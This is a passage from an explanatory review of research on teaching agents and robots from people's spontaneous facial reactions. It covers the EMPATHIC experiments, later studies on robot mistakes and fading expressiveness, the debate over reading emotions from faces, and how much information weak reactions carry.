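| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.06 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.11 |

A is now 57% likely to be the passenger, and the two most likely rankings both give it that role. They tie because the reaction to B looked negative but didn't show how bad B was, and the bus hasn't hit C yet. If the bus hits C and the mapping gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the first ranking rises to 41% and the second falls to 25%.

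The tie would have little effect on the bus, which should pursue A either way, but more effect on a vacuum that has to choose between bumping a chair and tangling the fringe.

The two losses were also hard to tell apart with real faces, because people's gestures after a roadblock and after a parked car looked much alike. Cui and colleagues used predictions from the recorded episodes to test how well the method recovers from a wrong starting belief. The method found the right ranking from four of the six starting beliefs they tried. The hardest to recover from gave 90% probability to a ranking that placed the passenger correctly but swapped the two losses. They recommend starting with equal probabilities unless there is a good reason not to.

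### The assumption behind the update

Multiplying the mapping's outputs is correct only under certain conditions. Let m be a ranking, q the reward event and x the person's reaction. Cui and colleagues start from

P(m | q, x) = P(q | x, m) P(x | m) P(m) / P(q, x).

They then assume that P(x | m) = P(x), because the person sees the reward and reacts to that. This means we can't learn anything about which ranking is right from the person's face unless we know what the bus hit. P(x | m) then drops out, so P(m | q, x) is proportional to P(q | x, m) P(m), the product in the table.

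The assumption is reasonable for the filmed episodes because the bus chased all three kinds of object equally often, so participants would have seen about the same mixture of gains and losses whichever object was the passenger. The assumption is less reasonable when the bus is learning. A bus that chases the objects it has classified as passengers will get many frowns if it is wrong, so the frowns alone are evidence against its current ranking.

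The calculation can still work in that case, but it needs a different justification. Because the object the agent hit is known, the calculation requires the probability of this face given each possible reward. The mapping provides the reverse, the probability of each reward given this face. By Bayes' rule, the two are proportional only if the three rewards were equally common in the training data.

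Suppose instead that 60% of the training events were passengers and 20% were each kind of loss. A blank face, which reveals nothing, would produce outputs of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. After one blank face, the agent would assign a 60% probability to the object it had just hit being a passenger, and after two blank faces at the same kind of object, 82%. These probabilities would come entirely from how common passengers were in training. Dividing each output by the frequency of that reward in training would fix the problem. Robotaxi's random choice of targets kept the frequencies roughly balanced, but recordings of a reasonably good robot vacuum would contain many more successes than tangles.

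Multiplying also counts each reaction as separate evidence, even when several share one cause, such as a good mood. If someone in a good mood smiles during five collisions with A, and the mapping gives the first output in the example each time, the agent's confidence that A is the passenger rises from 50% to 92%.

Finally, the mapping assumes that people react to a given reward in the same way throughout. The virtual dog experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since people scored the same behaviour lower once they expected it.

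### Ranking from recorded faces

The researchers first tested the mapping on one randomly chosen episode from each participant, which they had kept out of training. They trained the mapping four times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of randomness in training. Its rankings were significantly better than random (p = 0.0024). Without the gesture labels, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.0207).

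These p-values are evidence that the mapping beat guessing, but they don't measure by how much. The mapping was tested on new episodes from people whose other two episodes it had already trained on. The method is meant to save people effort, but the better result depended on two researchers marking gestures frame by frame, which takes a lot of work.

The researchers also ran the mapping on the episodes they had tried to interpret themselves. With a few exceptions, it did badly on the participants they had found difficult and well on those they had found easy. This suggests that some people's faces reveal less, at least to a camera. If so, an average over 17 people is a poor guide to how well the method works for any one of them. That matters for a product like a robot vacuum, which would usually have only one or two owners to learn from.

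### Learning from live reactions

In the second test, the bus used the mapping to learn while somebody watched. After each reaction, it updated the probabilities of the six rankings, then followed a nearly optimal policy for the most likely ranking. This is the most important of the three tests because it is the only one in which reactions changed what an agent did.

It was also the least formal. The COVID-19 pandemic had prevented normal experiments, so the researchers recruited ten friends and ran the sessions at home. The friends were unpaid, had not practised driving the bus, and had not contributed to the training data.

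| Result | Sessions, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The bus ended with a positive return | 9 |
| The return was significantly higher than a random policy's | 8 |
| The most likely ranking at the end led to the best behaviour | 7 |
| The agent became confident in rankings that put the passenger first | 3 |

Nine positive returns would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0134), and so would seven sessions out of ten that ranked the passenger first. Two of the six possible rankings put the passenger first, so a random choice would do so a third of the time, and seven or more out of ten random choices would do so only about 2% of the time.

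However, only three sessions produced high confidence in a ranking. The bus acts on whichever ranking is most likely, even if its probability is only 30%, so it can earn money while the correct ranking is still uncertain. In most sessions, a few more misleading faces could have led it to pursue parked cars. That mistake is harmless in a game but would be more serious for a robot that might break something.

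Cui and colleagues suspect that paying and training the friends would have improved the results, which seems likely. The friends may also have been unusually willing to react, as people tend to be when a friend shows them an experiment. The ten sessions provide some evidence that the mapping works on new people, but they are too few to be conclusive.

### Transfer to the sorting robot

For the third test, the researchers applied a mapping trained on Robotaxi to the faces of people watching the robot arm. Because the new task had different rewards, they removed the part of the loss that distinguishes Robotaxi's three rewards and kept the part that distinguishes good from bad. This produced a "positivity score" for each moment. People were probably reacting to whole actions, such as picking up a bottle and moving it to the bin, so the researchers averaged the score over each movement.

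They then averaged each movement's score over the participants and ranked the eight movements. The ranking agreed fairly well with the money the movements had earned (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). The top three movements all involved cans, but the yellow can came sixth, behind a red bottle and a brown box.

This is encouraging evidence that a mapping can work in a task it was not trained on. Driving a bus on a screen and moving cans with a real robot arm look very different, and the mapping could transfer only because it does not use the task as input. But the test covered only eight movements, and all 14 observers were already in the training data, so it does not show whether the mapping would work for new people in a new task.

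The figure of 0.70 also comes from pooling the facial reactions of up to 14 people. Pooling works here because everyone wanted the cans in the bin, so individual differences in how they reacted partly cancelled out. It wouldn't help a robot vacuum learn one owner's preferences about the rug, because the neighbours' reactions would be evidence about the neighbours' preferences.

### What the mapping failed to predict

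The framework allows a mapping to predict other quantities besides reward, and several would be more useful. A prediction of optimality, for example, would tell the vacuum whether turning left just now was the best choice, without waiting for it to tangle the fringe. Cui and colleagues tried six of these statistics:

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Optimality | Whether the action was the best one available |
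| Value under the best policy | The expected return if the bus behaves perfectly afterwards |
| Value under the bus's policy | The expected return if it carries on as usual |
| Advantage under the best policy | How far the action falls short of the best one |
| Advantage under the bus's policy | How the action compares with what the bus usually does |
| Surprise | The difference between the two values |

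All six failed. As soon as the network's error on its training data started to fall, its error on other data rose, which means it was memorising the training data. It never did better than a model that always predicts the average.

Cui and colleagues think the main problem was what they call time-aliasing. If the bus makes a good turn and then immediately a bad one, the network gets almost identical few-second clips of the person's face for the two turns, but must learn to label one good and the other bad. The problem is smaller for collisions, because several steps usually pass between them. The labels may also have been slightly wrong, since the researchers calculated the statistics as if the game went on forever, although it ended after 200 steps.

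The abstract of the EMPATHIC paper lists reward, optimality and advantage as things a mapping could predict, but the experiments succeeded only with reward. MacGlashan and colleagues had argued that the scores people give deliberately resemble the advantage. The EMPATHIC mapping could not recover the advantage from facial reactions. Faces may still contain information about optimality and advantage, which a larger dataset or a better way of handling time might recover.

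### What later studies found

The EMPATHIC experiments provide good evidence that when attentive, paid observers, mostly students, watch an agent, their faces can be used to predict better than chance whether something good or bad has just happened. The evidence is weaker for strangers and new tasks, and the experiments don't test people who are busy, unpaid or bored.

Reanalyzing the original images could help settle how strong the signal is, but researchers must request access to the dataset that contains them, *Dataset for Paper "The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback"* (2020). *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented the same three results without new participants.

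Later studies have tested parts of the idea with other people and tasks, but none of those below repeats the whole process, from a spontaneous facial reaction to an inferred reward function and a better policy. Kim and colleagues came closest, using brain signals from 12 people. Their agents learned even when the signals were hard to decode, and decoding accuracy somewhat above chance was often enough. This makes a weak signal from faces seem more promising, although errors in reading faces may differ from errors in decoding brain signals.

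#### Players without a financial stake

*Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bears on whether people still show what they want when their pay doesn't depend on the agent. The researchers recorded 194 people through their own webcams as they played Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. In one game, the partner came over to help early, and in the other, it finished its own side first. Participants earned a flat $3.60, and nobody asked them to react.

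The researchers then trained four kinds of classifier to predict which partner each person preferred, if either. They started with survey answers and added measurements of the face, head and gaze. A perfect F1 score is 1, and simple guessing strategies scored between 0.25 and 0.33.

| Classifier | Survey alone | Survey and nonverbal signals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 |
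| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

The gains are small, but the survey answers were already a strong baseline. People had reported whether they liked the partner's behaviour and whether they found it annoying, so their faces could add only what those answers missed. Some of the improvement may be luck, because each score is the best of several versions of the input, and adding the nonverbal signals gave the researchers many more versions to choose from. They also excluded 166 of the 360 people they recruited, in some cases because the webcam hadn't captured enough of them. A home robot would have the same problem when its owner was facing the television.

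#### People following a robot

Qiping Zhang, joint lead author on EMPATHIC, later worked on a harder version of the problem. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023), Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues had 60 people follow a robot through a virtual warehouse with other pedestrians. The robot sometimes led them efficiently and sometimes spun on the spot or went the wrong way. Sensors in the virtual reality headset recorded participants' eyes and lips. The simulation paused every so often for them to rate the robot from 1 to 5 on competence, surprise and the clarity of its intentions.

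The researchers then asked 100 other people to guess these ratings from eight-second clips. Some annotators saw only an animated copy of the participant's face, others saw only a map of how everyone was moving, and others saw both. Machine learning models had the same information. The table gives the share of competence ratings that each guessed exactly, including the random forest, the most accurate model.

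| Method | Face only | Movement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Human annotators | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| Random forest | 33% | 52% | 52% |

The annotators did no better than chance when they saw only the face, even though they earned a bonus for each correct answer. The random forest did somewhat better, as the EMPATHIC mapping had. But when the random forest already had the map, adding the face made no difference to how accurately it judged competence. Faces did help the annotators judge how clear the robot's intentions had been.

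Nearly everybody would think a robot spinning on the spot is incompetent, so that rating is fairly easy to guess from the robot's behavior alone. Facial reactions might matter more where people disagree, as they do about rugs, but this study didn't test that. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models were much better at telling poor ratings from the rest than at predicting an exact rating. Part of that improvement comes from having only two answers to choose from, but the result still fits with EMPATHIC, where the mapping found the good object more easily than it separated the two bad ones.

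#### Mistakes that people notice without showing it

The most discouraging result comes from *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), which used recordings of 40 people who each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with an animated face. The robot followed a script with deliberate mistakes, such as interrupting or making irrelevant comments. After replying to each thing it said, participants pressed a button to indicate whether it had made a mistake, so the researchers did not have to assume that people had noticed every planned mistake.

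None of the models could detect these mistakes from people's faces. The best had an AUC of 0.48, meaning that if it were given one exchange with a mistake and one without, it would score the one with the mistake higher 48% of the time, slightly less often than chance. The same kind of model had an AUC of 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could recognise confusion when it was visible.

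Janssens and colleagues then showed 20 of the exchanges, without sound, to 17 people. They classified 56% correctly and identified only half of the mistakes. Since 14 of the 20 exchanges contained no mistake, always answering "no mistake" would have scored 70%, and even the best rater just matched that. The raters agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. The researchers conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it.

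This may not apply to every robot. Participants lost nothing when the robot made a mistake in a scripted conversation about recipes, and they may have expected it to be odd. They also had a button for reporting mistakes, which could have made frowning seem unnecessary. The participants in EMPATHIC had no such button and lost $5 when the bus hit a parked car.

Physical mistakes may be easier to detect. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, almost every robot error drew a reaction, and about 64% of the errors that spread to later steps of the task drew further ones. But those reactions included speech and other behaviour that a facial camera would miss. Their tone also changed when a robot kept making mistakes, and some participants began to jeer. A mapping that associates laughter with success would then classify those mistakes as successes.

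Better sensors might recover some of what ordinary cameras miss. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) filmed bystanders from below the chin with a camera worn around the neck and reconstructed their expressions from the footage. Their model detected robot errors better than methods based on OpenFace or ordinary video. It worked especially well on people whose other reactions it had trained on, which supports Cui and colleagues' expectation that a mapping trained on a particular user would do better than a general one. However, few people would probably wear a neck camera to watch a robot vacuum.

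#### Reactions that fade

In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) examined two longer interactions to see whether people keep reacting. They added up the strength of all the facial action units as a rough measure of how expressive people were.

In the Space Invaders sessions with the Nao robot, 72 people were more expressive when the robot's ship came over to help in games three and four than in games five and six. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because in the last two games the ship came over only after clearing its own side. Even when the strategy was the same, though, people were significantly less expressive during the ship's third visit in game four than during its first visit in game three, only minutes earlier.

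The other interaction was a photography session in which a small robot told jokes, moved around and took six pictures of each of 40 people. Their expressiveness fell slightly over the whole session but rose as each photograph approached.

A fading reaction is a problem for a mapping with fixed outputs. If an owner frowns strongly at the first tangle and barely moves their face at the twentieth, the mapping will treat the twentieth as less bad, although the owner may mind it as much or more. Candon and colleagues therefore recommend that models take the history of the interaction into account. The EMPATHIC mapping uses only a few seconds of video at a time, so it can't tell whether an owner who has stopped frowning still minds.

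## Whether an agent can tell what a person is reacting to

The EMPATHIC experiments used the mapping to interpret a face only when the bus had just hit something, and participants had little else to react to. The owner of a robot vacuum might frown because of a tangled rug fringe, a bump against a chair two seconds earlier, or a phone call. If the vacuum picks the wrong cause, it learns something false, even if it measures the frown perfectly. This probably makes credit assignment the hardest technical problem in learning from reactions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the laboratory are often busy with their own tasks, so an agent would also have to infer whether a reaction is related to its behaviour.

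### When people react

Cui and colleagues timed the start of each gesture against the bus's collisions to decide how much video to give the mapping. Reactions tended to start between 2.8 seconds before a collision and 3.6 seconds after. Frowns and nods most often started about 1.5 seconds after a collision.

Participants could react early because they could see where the bus was heading. But some reactions that appeared early may have been late reactions to the previous collision, and comparing start times can't distinguish the two.

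Suppose a vacuum bumps a chair and picks up some crumbs two seconds later. If its owner's reactions have the same range of timing, a reaction to the bump could start between 2.8 seconds before it and 3.6 seconds after it, and a reaction to the crumbs between 0.8 seconds before the bump and 5.6 seconds after it. The table shows which event each reaction could refer to, with times counted from the bump.

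| Time | Owner's reaction | Possible cause, if people can react early | Possible cause, if they react only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 seconds | Winces | Bump | Neither |
| 1.5 seconds | Frowns | Bump or crumbs | Bump |
| 3 seconds | Smiles | Bump or crumbs | Bump or crumbs |
| 4.5 seconds | Nods | Crumbs | Crumbs |

If people can react early, the two ranges overlap for 4.4 seconds. If the vacuum uses only reactions that follow an event, the overlap shrinks to 1.6 seconds, but the vacuum misses the wince. The best EMPATHIC mapping also used only video from the collision onwards. That doesn't prove early reactions are uninformative, because the researchers chose the window that gave the lowest error on a small dataset.

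The vacuum can't assume that its owner frowned at the bump and smiled at the crumbs, because it is still trying to learn whether the owner minds bumps. It could wait for bumps that happen apart from other events and check whether the owner frowns at those too. It could also pause between actions, but to prevent any overlap it would have to keep events 3.6 seconds apart, or 6.4 seconds if people can react early, which would make it very slow.

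These times come from people watching a simple game, and busy people may react later. When Stiber and colleagues had people build a bench with a robot arm, the system detected a reaction an average of 7.7 seconds after a mistake. On a packing task, where people only watched the robot, the average was 5.4 seconds.

Sometimes even researchers can't tell when a reaction started. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, one limb at a time. The robot made deliberate mistakes, either adding extra movements or stopping early. Some people responded late and others ignored the mistake, so the researchers couldn't reliably identify when anyone noticed it. They therefore gave everything a person did during one limb's demonstration a single label, correct or mistaken, based on the person's verdict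 afterwards.

### What a smile means

Even when the timing of a reaction is clear, the agent has to determine whether the reaction is positive or negative. The dance study reports the average number of times people made each gesture per demonstration.

| Gesture | Robot danced correctly | Robot made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |
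| Lowered eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |

People smiled about twice as often when the robot got the dance wrong as when it got it right. If we treat these averages as rough probabilities and assume that mistakes are as common as successes, a smile raises the probability of a mistake from 50% to about 68%. A frown raises it only slightly more, to 72%, and a head shake raises it to 95%.

With only 11 participants, a few expressive people could account for much of this, and Hayes and colleagues ran no significance tests for that reason. They also describe smiles and nods as common responses to correct dancing, which is hard to reconcile with their counts. The broad categories may partly explain the mismatch. One participant nodded after each correct movement and stopped when the robot made another mistake. If that mistake came in the same demonstration, the approving nods would count as reactions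 to a mistake.

Cui and colleagues found a similar problem with smiles, which made up a large share of the gestures in their videos but were not strongly related to gains or losses. Frowns tended to accompany losses, and nods tended to accompany gains. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise, and an agent using that rule would have learned very little from these participants.

Smiles still helped GELI learn from video calls, where people may smile for different reasons than when they watch a bus hit a parked car.

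### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

Some systems try to interpret reactions by first identifying an emotion, such as anger or happiness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether people scowl when angry, smile when happy, and so on. It concluded that they do so more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough to infer an emotion confidently from a face.

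Part of their argument concerns *reliability*, or how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face. They cite an analysis of 76 studies in which reliability averaged 22% and ranged from 11% to 35% across emotions. They also discuss *specificity*, or how rarely people make that face when they don't feel the emotion. Most studies don't report specificity, although a program needs it to interpret a face.

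Suppose an owner is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 22% of those moments. If the owner scowls during only 1% of other moments, a scowl means anger 54% of the time. If the owner also scowls while concentrating, and so scowls during 10% of other moments, a scowl means anger only 10% of the time.

Smiles are not specific to happiness either. In one study that Barrett and colleagues describe, only eight of 55 winning judo fighters gave the raised-cheek smile that supposedly shows real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Across that study and a second one, interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Similarly, an owner might smile at a vacuum mostly while interacting with a guest.

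The review also questions whether findings generalise to other cultures and situations. For example, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tend to interpret a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, while the common view treats it as fear. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that they used varied facial movements for the same emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent and distinctive faces.

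Researchers who take the *basic-emotion approach* defend the link between faces and emotions. They think that each emotion has a typical face, and that people depart from it for reasons such as hiding their feelings or following cultural rules about showing them. Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, co-wrote a response to an earlier newspaper article by Barrett, defending the evidence that people interpret facial expressions similarly around the world. But he has also co-written that facial movements and emotional experiences do not match one to one. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much faces vary and why.

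The defenders' best evidence comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), which analysed thousands of reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average expressions of a video's viewers predicted their average emotional experience very accurately. Facial movements also had largely the same meaning across cultures, although individuals varied a lot.

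Those findings are compatible with much of Barrett's argument because averaging over many people removes individual variation, as it did in the EMPATHIC test with the sorting robot. A robot vacuum with one owner can average its owner's reactions over many days, but this won't correct for an owner who consistently smiles when annoyed.

Other researchers think that faces convey judgments about events more than emotions. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes appraisal theories, in which parts of an expression come from how a person evaluates an event, such as whether they expected it. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (2023) argues that many "angry" faces convey condemnation, while "happy" ones can convey approval or an attempt to appease someone.

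This would be encouraging for learning rewards from faces. A vacuum only needs to detect whether its owner disapproves of the tangle, without distinguishing anger from sadness or disgust. An appeasing smile would still be a problem, though people may have less reason to appease a vacuum than a colleague.

### What training on outcomes avoids

The EMPATHIC mapping avoids some of these problems because it learns directly from whether the participant has just gained or lost money, without trying to identify an emotion. Nobody has to decide in advance what a smile means. If smiles are unrelated to gains, training should teach the network to ignore them.

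Outcomes are also easier to verify than emotions. Barrett and colleagues point out that scientists have no objective measure of which emotion somebody is feeling, so they rely on what participants report or observers infer. The bus's earnings are objective, but they show what the participant wants only if the participant cares about the money.

The mapping's task is also easier because telling good outcomes from bad ones requires less detail than naming an emotion. In one study in the review, Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania heard a story and chose a face to match it. They picked the expected face more often than chance only when it differed from the alternative in how pleasant it looked. This fits with the EMPATHIC mapping's difficulty in telling a small loss from a large one.

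However, training on outcomes doesn't enable the mapping to separate reactions to the agent from reactions to other things. The mapping was trained only on moments when the bus had hit something, so it had no examples of the faces people make when nothing relevant has happened. A robot vacuum using the same mapping all day would treat every smile at a phone as evidence about its cleaning.

The mapping also assumes that a facial expression means roughly the same thing in different tasks. In *Context reconsidered*, Barrett argues that the psychological meaning of any individual signal is "entirely relational", so it depends on the other signals and the situation. If that were strictly true, a mapping that leaves out the task should fail whenever the task changes. The EMPATHIC mapping did fairly well when it moved from the bus to the robot arm, which is some evidence against the strict version.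 But both tasks involved the same people in the same kind of study, with money at stake, so the contexts may not have differed in the ways that matter most.

### Reactions to something else

Candon often shows audiences a clip of a woman playing Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. When an alien hits her spaceship and she loses her first life of the game, she suddenly looks confused and upset. Someone who saw only her face might conclude that the partner had done something wrong. Candon told Robohub that an agent should filter out reactions like this when it learns about its own behaviour.

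Knowing what else could cause a frown can help an agent interpret it. In the earlier example, the frown rate is 60% for owners who care about the rug and 10% for those who don't, so one frown raises the probability that the owner cares from 50% to 86%.

Suppose the owner drops a mug just as the fringe tangles, and a dropped mug alone makes anybody frown 90% of the time. If the two causes work independently, an owner who cares about the fringe will frown with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 96%, and an owner who doesn't care will frown with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 91%. The frown now raises the probability that the owner cares to only 51%. A vacuum that doesn't detect the mug will still calculate 86%.

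The Space Invaders study, which recorded 194 players by webcam, tested whether this sort of context helps classifiers predict if a player preferred early help, late help or neither.

As in the tests of facial action units, the researchers scored the predictions with F1. For each possible answer, *precision* is the share of the classifier's predictions of that answer that were right, and *recall* is the share of people with that answer whom the classifier identified. The score is

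F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall),

so it is low if either measure is low. The researchers calculated F1 for each of the three answers and took the average.

Of the 194 players, 116 preferred late help, 50 preferred early help and 28 had no preference. A program that always predicts "late" has a precision of 60% and a recall of 100% on that answer, for an F1 of 0.75. Its F1 on each of the other two answers is zero, so its average F1 is 0.25, even though its prediction is correct for 60% of the players.

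Adding nonverbal signals to the survey answers raised the best score from 0.52 to 0.56. Candon and colleagues then added game records, such as the number of enemies destroyed and lives remaining, or information about the players, such as their personality and how often they played video games.

| Classifier | Survey and nonverbal signals | With more context | Context in the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
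| Support vector machine | 0.56 | 0.60 | Game |
| Random forest | 0.55 | 0.59 | Game and player |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.54 | 0.57 | Game and player |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.47 | 0.54 | Player |

All four classifiers improved with more context. But the researchers never tested the survey and game records without the nonverbal signals, so the game records may have improved the predictions without helping the classifiers interpret faces. For example, players may have preferred the partner from the game in which they kept more lives.

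Every classifier in the published paper used survey answers, so the study can't show how well an agent would do with only the player's face. Candon told Robohub that the researchers had also tried to predict preferences from just facial reactions, gaze and head orientation, and could do so "decently well".

How the researchers summarised the video also limited what the classifiers could learn about causes. In some versions, they separated the partner's visits to the player's side of the screen, plus about seven seconds before and after each visit, from the rest of the game. This separation shows whether the player looked different while the partner was helping. But if an alien hit the player's ship during a visit, the player's dismay would still count as a reaction to the partner.

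One of the most useful nonverbal features for the random forest mostly reflected blinking. People may blink less when they are concentrating on a difficult game, so this feature could depend more on the game than on what they thought of their partner.

A game can supply a complete record of these other causes, but a robot vacuum would have to monitor phone calls, dropped mugs and remarks from the next room, and then work out which ones matter to its owner.

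### How history changes a reaction

The same person may also react differently to the same event because of what happened earlier. People in the *REACT* recordings became less expressive over time, but in the photography sessions, the number of robot actions they had already seen explained little of the variation in their expressiveness. Candon and colleagues suggest that expressiveness also depends on many other factors, so adjusting for time alone wouldn't be enough.

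The dance study gives examples of earlier mistakes affecting later reactions. Eight of the 11 participants said they had thought the robot understood the dance fairly well until it made its first mistake. Afterwards, some paid less attention. One looked away throughout a demonstration that the robot got right, and another took something out of a pocket. They weren't watching, so their lack of reaction didn't mean that they disliked the dancing.

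A smile's meaning may reverse when a robot repeats its mistakes. Some participants appeared amused by the robot's first mistake but appeared to react negatively to later ones. A robot vacuum could count its tangles, but it would also need to learn after how many its owner stops being amused.

### How people differ

In the dance study, the researchers counted an average of 32 gestures per participant. One participant made more than 77, and three made hardly any, even when they noticed a mistake. Comparing each person's face with how it usually looks would help with someone who is always smiling or frowning, but not with someone whose expression barely changes.

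Other people show reactions that seem to contradict their judgments. During one demonstration, a participant frowned for several seconds, sighed, closed their eyes and frowned again. When the robot asked whether it had danced correctly, the participant answered "affirmative". The participant may have been tired or bored, or wanted the session to end. If they were tired, the robot should trust the answer, but if they just wanted to leave, it should trust the frown.

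Reactions can also reveal complaints that people would rather not make. One participant told Stiber and colleagues that it felt uncomfortable to say the robot arm had done something wrong, and that it was a relief when the arm detected the mistake without help. A system that accepted only button presses or spoken complaints might miss what this person thought.

The meaning of a facial gesture also varies by culture. A quick raise of the eyebrows can mean "yes" among Samoans, while adults in Japan consider it an impolite way to greet someone. EMPATHIC labelled seven gestures, including raised eyebrows, mostly on the faces of students in Texas. An agent using a mapping trained on those faces could easily misinterpret a Samoan owner who was agreeing with somebody.

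Even if a gesture has the same meaning everywhere, an agent can misread it because people differ in how strongly they express themselves. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* found that many expressions were more subtle in Japan than in North America and Europe. A vacuum that learned to interpret frowns from American owners might underestimate how much Japanese owners mind tangles.

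### Detecting that a robot has made a mistake

Some researchers avoid part of the problem by trying to detect only whether a robot has just made a mistake, not how good its behaviour was or what the person would have preferred. Stiber and colleagues built a robot arm that works this way. It checks whether it has just moved, which rules out some unrelated reactions, and it asks the person a question, so they can correct it when it is wrong.

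The next table compares this arm with the version that waited for people to report mistakes. It counts only mistakes that participants later said they had noticed.

| Measure | Building a bench | Packing boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, with reactions | 9.0 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Average delay, reports only | 11.2 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Mistakes detected, with reactions | 100% | 100% |
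| Mistakes detected, reports only | 100% | 92% |
| Share detected through reactions, in the version that used them | 38.5% | 53.8% |

Participants reported many of the mistakes themselves, so the 100% figures don't mean that the arm could detect every mistake from people's reactions. Some of the reactions were spoken, such as "you missed it". Facial expressions triggered 60% of the detections that came from reactions on the bench task and 86% on the packing task, or about 23% and 46% of all the mistakes on those tasks.

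Those shares could understate what the facial classifier can do, since it got no credit when somebody spoke up first. But the study doesn't report how often the arm asked a question when nothing was wrong. Without that figure, the classifier is hard to judge, since one that interrupted people constantly would also detect many mistakes.

The speed advantage is also hard to attribute to faces. On the bench task, the system detected mistakes about two seconds sooner through reactions than through reports. On the packing task, reports were slightly faster, but not significantly. People also reported mistakes sooner to the arm that asked questions than to the one that didn't, by about 1.5 seconds on the bench task and 2.7 on the packing task. So part of the improvement came from people reporting sooner, perhaps because the questions encouraged them to speak.

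The results are still encouraging for use with new people, because the facial classifier was trained on an earlier dataset and detected some mistakes for first-time users. But the neck-mounted camera that Parreira and colleagues tested worked best on people whose other reactions were in its training data. In the recipe conversations described earlier, no model could detect the robot's mistakes from faces. Reactions may be easier to use when a robot arm visibly drops a pipe than when a robot makes an irrelevant remark.

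Datasets often make the problem easier by leaving out competing causes. For example, Bremers and colleagues recorded people reacting to videos online for their Bystander Affect Detection dataset. Candon and colleagues note that these people weren't working with a robot or giving it feedback. Researchers can be fairly sure that someone who grimaces during a video is reacting to it, but they can't be as sure of the cause when the same person is cooking beside a robot. The ERR@HRI challenges, which began in 2024, give competing teams shared recordings of people interacting with robots, so their detectors are easier to compare.

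Even a perfect detector would not fully solve credit assignment. In the packing task, the arm once stopped for seven seconds between the two boxes while holding a pair of earbuds. The researchers included this pause because not everyone would consider it a mistake. Someone who frowned at it might have wanted the arm to hurry up or thought it was about to choose the wrong box.

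## Whether more data or other signals make up for weak reactions

The owner of a robot vacuum might press a feedback button a few dozen times a year, while a camera in the living room could record thousands of smiles and frowns. Enough of these weak signals might replace a few strong ones, but that depends on how weak they are and, even more, on why they are sometimes wrong.

### How many reactions equal one button press

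Suppose the vacuum thinks its owner is equally likely to mind or not mind a tangled fringe. This uncertainty amounts to 1 bit. If a signal gives the right answer with probability p, the uncertainty left afterwards is the *entropy*

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

so the signal provides 1 − H(p) bits.

A reaction that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits of information, because H(0.6) = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 and 1 − 0.971 ≈ 0.03. A button press that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, because H(0.9) = 0.469. By this measure, about 18 reactions carry as much information as one press.

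| How often the signal is right | Bits per signal | Signals needed to match one button press |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 55% | 0.007 | 73 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 18 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 1 |

Near 50% accuracy, halving a signal's edge over guessing, for example from 60% to 55%, cuts its information to about a quarter. A single reaction may be less than 60% accurate. The six EMPATHIC researchers ordered 60% of pairs correctly on average, but they had watched a whole shortened episode of each person's face.

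Eighteen is also a minimum, because adding up the bits assumes that every reaction gives the vacuum new information. A tenth frown about the same question adds little once nine others have made the answer likely. A majority vote of 19 reactions that are each right 60% of the time is right 81% of the time. Reaching 90% takes about 40 reactions, or about five months with two tangles a week and a reaction to each.

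### Errors that don't average out

These figures assume that errors are independent, so a misleading frown today doesn't make one tomorrow any more likely. But an owner with a toothache may frown at everything for a week. If the errors of any two reactions have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n reactions is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred reactions are worth about nine independent ones, and even an unlimited supply is never worth more than ten.

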